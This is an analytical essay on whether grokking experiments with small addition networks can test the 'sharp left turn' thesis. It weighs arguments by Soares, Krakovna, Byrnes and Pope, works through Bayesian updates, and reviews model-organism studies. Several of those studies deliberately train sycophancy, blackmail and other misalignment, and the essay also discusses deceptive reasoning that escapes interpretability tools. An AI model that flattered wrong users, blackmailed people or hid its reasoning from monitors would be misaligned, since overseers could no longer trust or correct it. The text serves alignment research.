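A result supports claim 2, that alignment techniques fail during the transition, only if that result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Before training any networks, a researcher should therefore ask believers and sceptics what results they expect. Their published arguments are about advanced AI, so working out their predictions for an addition network takes some inference.

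### What would change Soares's mind

Soares said in advance that if a language model learned to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions, this would be "not much evidence either way" about the difficulty of alignment. By analogy, chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. He expects AI systems to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, which would give people a false sense of security.

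By this reasoning, high compliance during the memorization phase is no evidence against him. It is only the baseline for measuring what happens later.

He also said his view could change if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if he saw AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He can't specify those thresholds but hopes to recognize them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him that he was wrong, but too late for him to redirect his work. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available.

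A network that groks addition does not cross the kind of threshold that "sharp left turn" refers to. Studying such a network could add only slightly to a technical understanding of intelligence. Researchers have studied these networks in great detail and still disagree about whether some of them add by the clock method or the pizza method.

### Which way alignment generalizes

Krakovna later reviewed her breakdown of the sharp left turn and still endorsed it, but she had come to see the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model. The broader model requires claim 1, that capabilities generalize far, and claim 3, that humans fail to intervene. It doesn't require capabilities to arrive simultaneously or in a discrete jump, and it requires only a weaker form of claim 2, in which, for example, interpretability tools might fail to detect deceptive reasoning in a more powerful system.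 She expects most such failures to have causes other than the techniques being fundamentally inadequate for the transition. If every constraint survived grokking, that would be evidence against the sharp left turn but would barely count against the broader model.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and neuroscience researcher, sets out both sides of the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He defines the turn as the point at which AI becomes capable of open-ended learning on its own. Mathematicians can learn this way. If they are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics without any new training data, because they generate ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those.

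An AI that could do this in any field would keep giving itself new options and new ways of thinking. Its capabilities would carry over to these new situations, because experiments and consistency checks reveal false beliefs and failed plans everywhere. No comparable check would reveal that its goals had drifted from what its developers wanted.

Byrnes attributes the opposite argument, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, Byrnes opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences can cover things nobody yet knows how to do.

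The input rule (refuse whenever the first number is between 100 and 112) has this property at first, because a network can apply it to unseen pairs that it can't yet add.

Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends partly on how closely humans supervise the AI. The optimistic case is stronger if humans can clarify their preferences whenever the AI discovers something new, but he expects AI to eventually learn without this help, and he leans pessimistic. When a commenter pointed to the good behaviour of current language models, he replied that it could not settle the disagreement because those models had not yet gone through a sharp left turn. He would have even more reason to say this of an addition network, which never encounters a situation it created itself.

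### Pope's doubts about evolution and grokking

Pope argues that human capability leapt because culture began to preserve what individuals learned, almost all of which had previously died with them. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to update the genome once. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

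AI developers don't leave a comparable resource unused, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap. A commenter objects that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups. Culture already existed by then, so its first appearance can't explain this second leap.

Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working in both cases, arguing that training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances makes it more likely to act similarly in similar ones. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and doesn't expect any of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. He proposes testing this by picking a pair at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

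Such tests would use real language models, a major advantage over an addition network. But most of the advances on his list modestly improve efficiency or architecture, so someone who fears a much larger change could accept all 88 results without becoming less worried.

The first paper on grokking excited Pope, but by 2023 he thought he had been far too excited. He said grokking was probably an unimportant artefact of optimization. He saw it as no more connected to the core of how deep learning generalizes than the ability of a network trained on one set of handwritten digits to read another. He also objects that memorization doesn't generalize at all, so comparing it with the general solution reveals little about how networks choose among several ways to generalize.

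The training set that fits four refusal rules partly answers this second objection, because the network has to choose between rules that all generalize, but it doesn't answer the first. Pope recommends studying abrupt changes in more realistic systems, such as the formation of induction heads. For him, even a clear result from modular addition would need a counterpart in such systems.

### How far a result should move someone

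Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives claim 2 a probability of 30%, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A researcher stores arbitrary exceptions in a network, removes their examples from the training data, and finds that the network has lost the exceptions after grokking. Believers had given this outcome a probability of 96% and sceptics 80%, since both know that weight decay shrinks weights the training data doesn't support. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the odds rise to 0.51 and the probability of claim 2 rises to 34%. If both groups had given the outcome the same probability, the probability of claim 2 would have stayed at 30%.

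Running more networks doesn't fix this, because they share the same task, architecture and weight decay. After the first few networks lose their exceptions, both camps expect the rest to do so too. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 for each of 20 networks would raise the probability from 30% to 94%, but only by wrongly treating the runs as independent evidence about claim 2.

It would be more informative if networks lost a compressible constraint while its examples were still in the training data. Suppose networks that grok after a long delay stop applying the input rule to held-out pairs when they grok, while networks that learn to add without a delay keep the rule, as do networks that keep memorizing random answers. Weight decay alone wouldn't explain this pattern, because the rule takes little to store and the data still support it. Pope's reasoning also implies that the rule would survive.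 Its loss should be less surprising to someone who thinks that a new mechanism doesn't inherit the properties of the one it suddenly replaces.

If believers give this outcome a probability of 60% and sceptics give it 10%, the likelihood ratio is 6, and seeing the outcome would raise a 30% belief in claim 2 to 72%. But this assumes that the network is a good model of what would happen in an advanced AI.

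Let t be the probability that it is. If it isn't, the outcome has the same probability, say 20%, whether or not claim 2 is true. The likelihood ratio becomes

(0.6t + 0.2(1 − t)) / (0.1t + 0.2(1 − t))

| Probability that the network is a good model | Likelihood ratio | Belief in claim 2 if the outcome occurs | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 72% | 16% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 53% | 23% |
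| 10% | 1.3 | 35% | 29% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why the quality of the analogy matters. When t is 10%, the most informative outcome changes belief about as little as the loss of the unsupported exceptions did. Byrnes and Pope would probably both choose low values of t, for different reasons, and could reasonably keep their opposing views whatever the networks did.

Even the 60% makes the experiment look more informative than it is. Soares could believe claim 2 and still expect the rule to survive, since an addition network has no goal that the rule obstructs. Before running the experiment, the researcher should ask people on both sides to write down their probabilities. If the numbers are nearly the same, the experiment can't settle their disagreement, though it may still be worth running to learn about grokking.

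The comparison task with reserved facts might distinguish between the two positions more clearly, because it tests whether a capability generalizes farther than a constraint. Soares disagrees with Pope and Millidge on this point, although the experiment covers only one task and a rule that the researcher invented.

### The case for and against toy experiments

A small experiment could refute the claim that every sudden gain in capability breaks earlier training. One properly controlled network in which a trained constraint survives the transition would be enough. This result would not refute Soares, who says that alignment fails "by default" and allows that a technical solution could prevent it. A single counterexample would also refute the reverse claim, that a network never loses a simple rule while its training data support it.

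Small networks can also reveal why a failure happens. That mechanism might carry over from addition networks to language models, although the failure rate is unlikely to. Varma and colleagues used circuit efficiency to predict ungrokking before they observed it. If compliance consistently fell when a constraint needed more weight norm than the data could justify, researchers could look for the same trade-off in the alignment training of a larger model.

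Grokking experiments can also be used to test measuring tools, because the researcher knows the right answer. A method for telling whether a network has erased a rule or only overridden it should give different results for a network that learned the rule and one that never did. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researcher can check the method's conclusions on every one. This use doesn't depend on whether the sharp left turn will happen.

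However, these networks are not agents, and the transition gives them only one new skill. The transition is also largely a product of regularization. Researchers at Google PAIR trained over a thousand small models with different settings to tell whether the first three digits in a string of 0s and 1s included an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the models only memorized the training data. With more, they memorized first and then generalized. With still more, training and test loss fell together, and with too much, the models learned nothing.

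A jump that depends on one setting is a poor model of the sharp left turn Soares describes. Testing the networks that generalize without a delay partly addresses this problem, because if they also lose the constraint, the failure doesn't depend on the artificial delay.

The objections about agency, breadth and regularization are strong enough to rule out a direct forecast about advanced AI. They apply much less to using small networks to test tools, though that use has a different problem.

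### Lessons from model organisms

Alignment researchers already study systems that they have deliberately trained to fail. They call these systems model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses them because very small datasets can produce clear, controlled failures. To produce sycophancy, for example, the researchers trained a model only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed. The trained model fails by also agreeing with users who are wrong.

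Such organisms are usually full language models, so they are much closer to deployed AI than an addition network is, but they can still mislead researchers about how well a tool works. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) examined 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The average difference in internal activity between an organism and its original model, over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, was often enough to reveal the subject of the training. An AI investigator with access to this difference identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

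An interpretability tool might succeed on a model organism by finding a trace that ordinary training wouldn't leave, so success in such a test may not carry over to ordinarily trained models. The team suspects that the trace is a form of overfitting to data that all share one theme. Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to train.

Conversely, a good interpretability tool can look worse than it is when tested on a damaged organism. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published organisms with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original versions had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and the retrained ones regained much of it. The more general ability an organism recovered, the more one common interpretability tool tended to improve at revealing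 its hidden rule.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities and has no obvious artefacts. The addition experiment already covers the first two by measuring compliance and task accuracy. The third is harder to satisfy. Refusals make up about 10% of the training data and have their own output token, so a tool may find the rule far more easily than it would find a value in a language model. A researcher could make the test more realistic by using fewer refusals or replacing "refuse" with an ordinary number, then check whether the tool still works.

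OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to the proposed experiment at a realistic scale. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after its initial training on text. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action and another on the same number about AIs that choose the misaligned one. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

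The documents had little effect in situations unlike those they described. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on aligned stories scored highest and the copy trained on misaligned stories scored lowest, as expected. On most tests of chat behaviour, these two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models had to act as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

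Soares could take this as a sign that early alignment training is shallow. But as the capability training continued, the models' scores improved on every chat test except one about blackmail, and this improvement fits Pope's expectations better. The multiple-choice scores are less encouraging. They stayed level or fell slightly for the copy trained on aligned stories and the copy trained without stories. For the copy trained on misaligned stories, they rose and then fell. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few. The experiment also had no sudden jump in capability, so it doesn't test whether alignment survives one.

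*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone (2026)* recommends tying each claim about alignment to the level at which researchers collected the evidence. In its tests, the same scaffold (the software built around a model) raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum but had no effect on another model's. If results can differ this much between two language models, a result from one-layer transformers should be stated just as narrowly, specifying the constraint, the weight decay, the data fraction and the number of networks that kept the rule. Any claim about a language model should wait until a language model has been tested.
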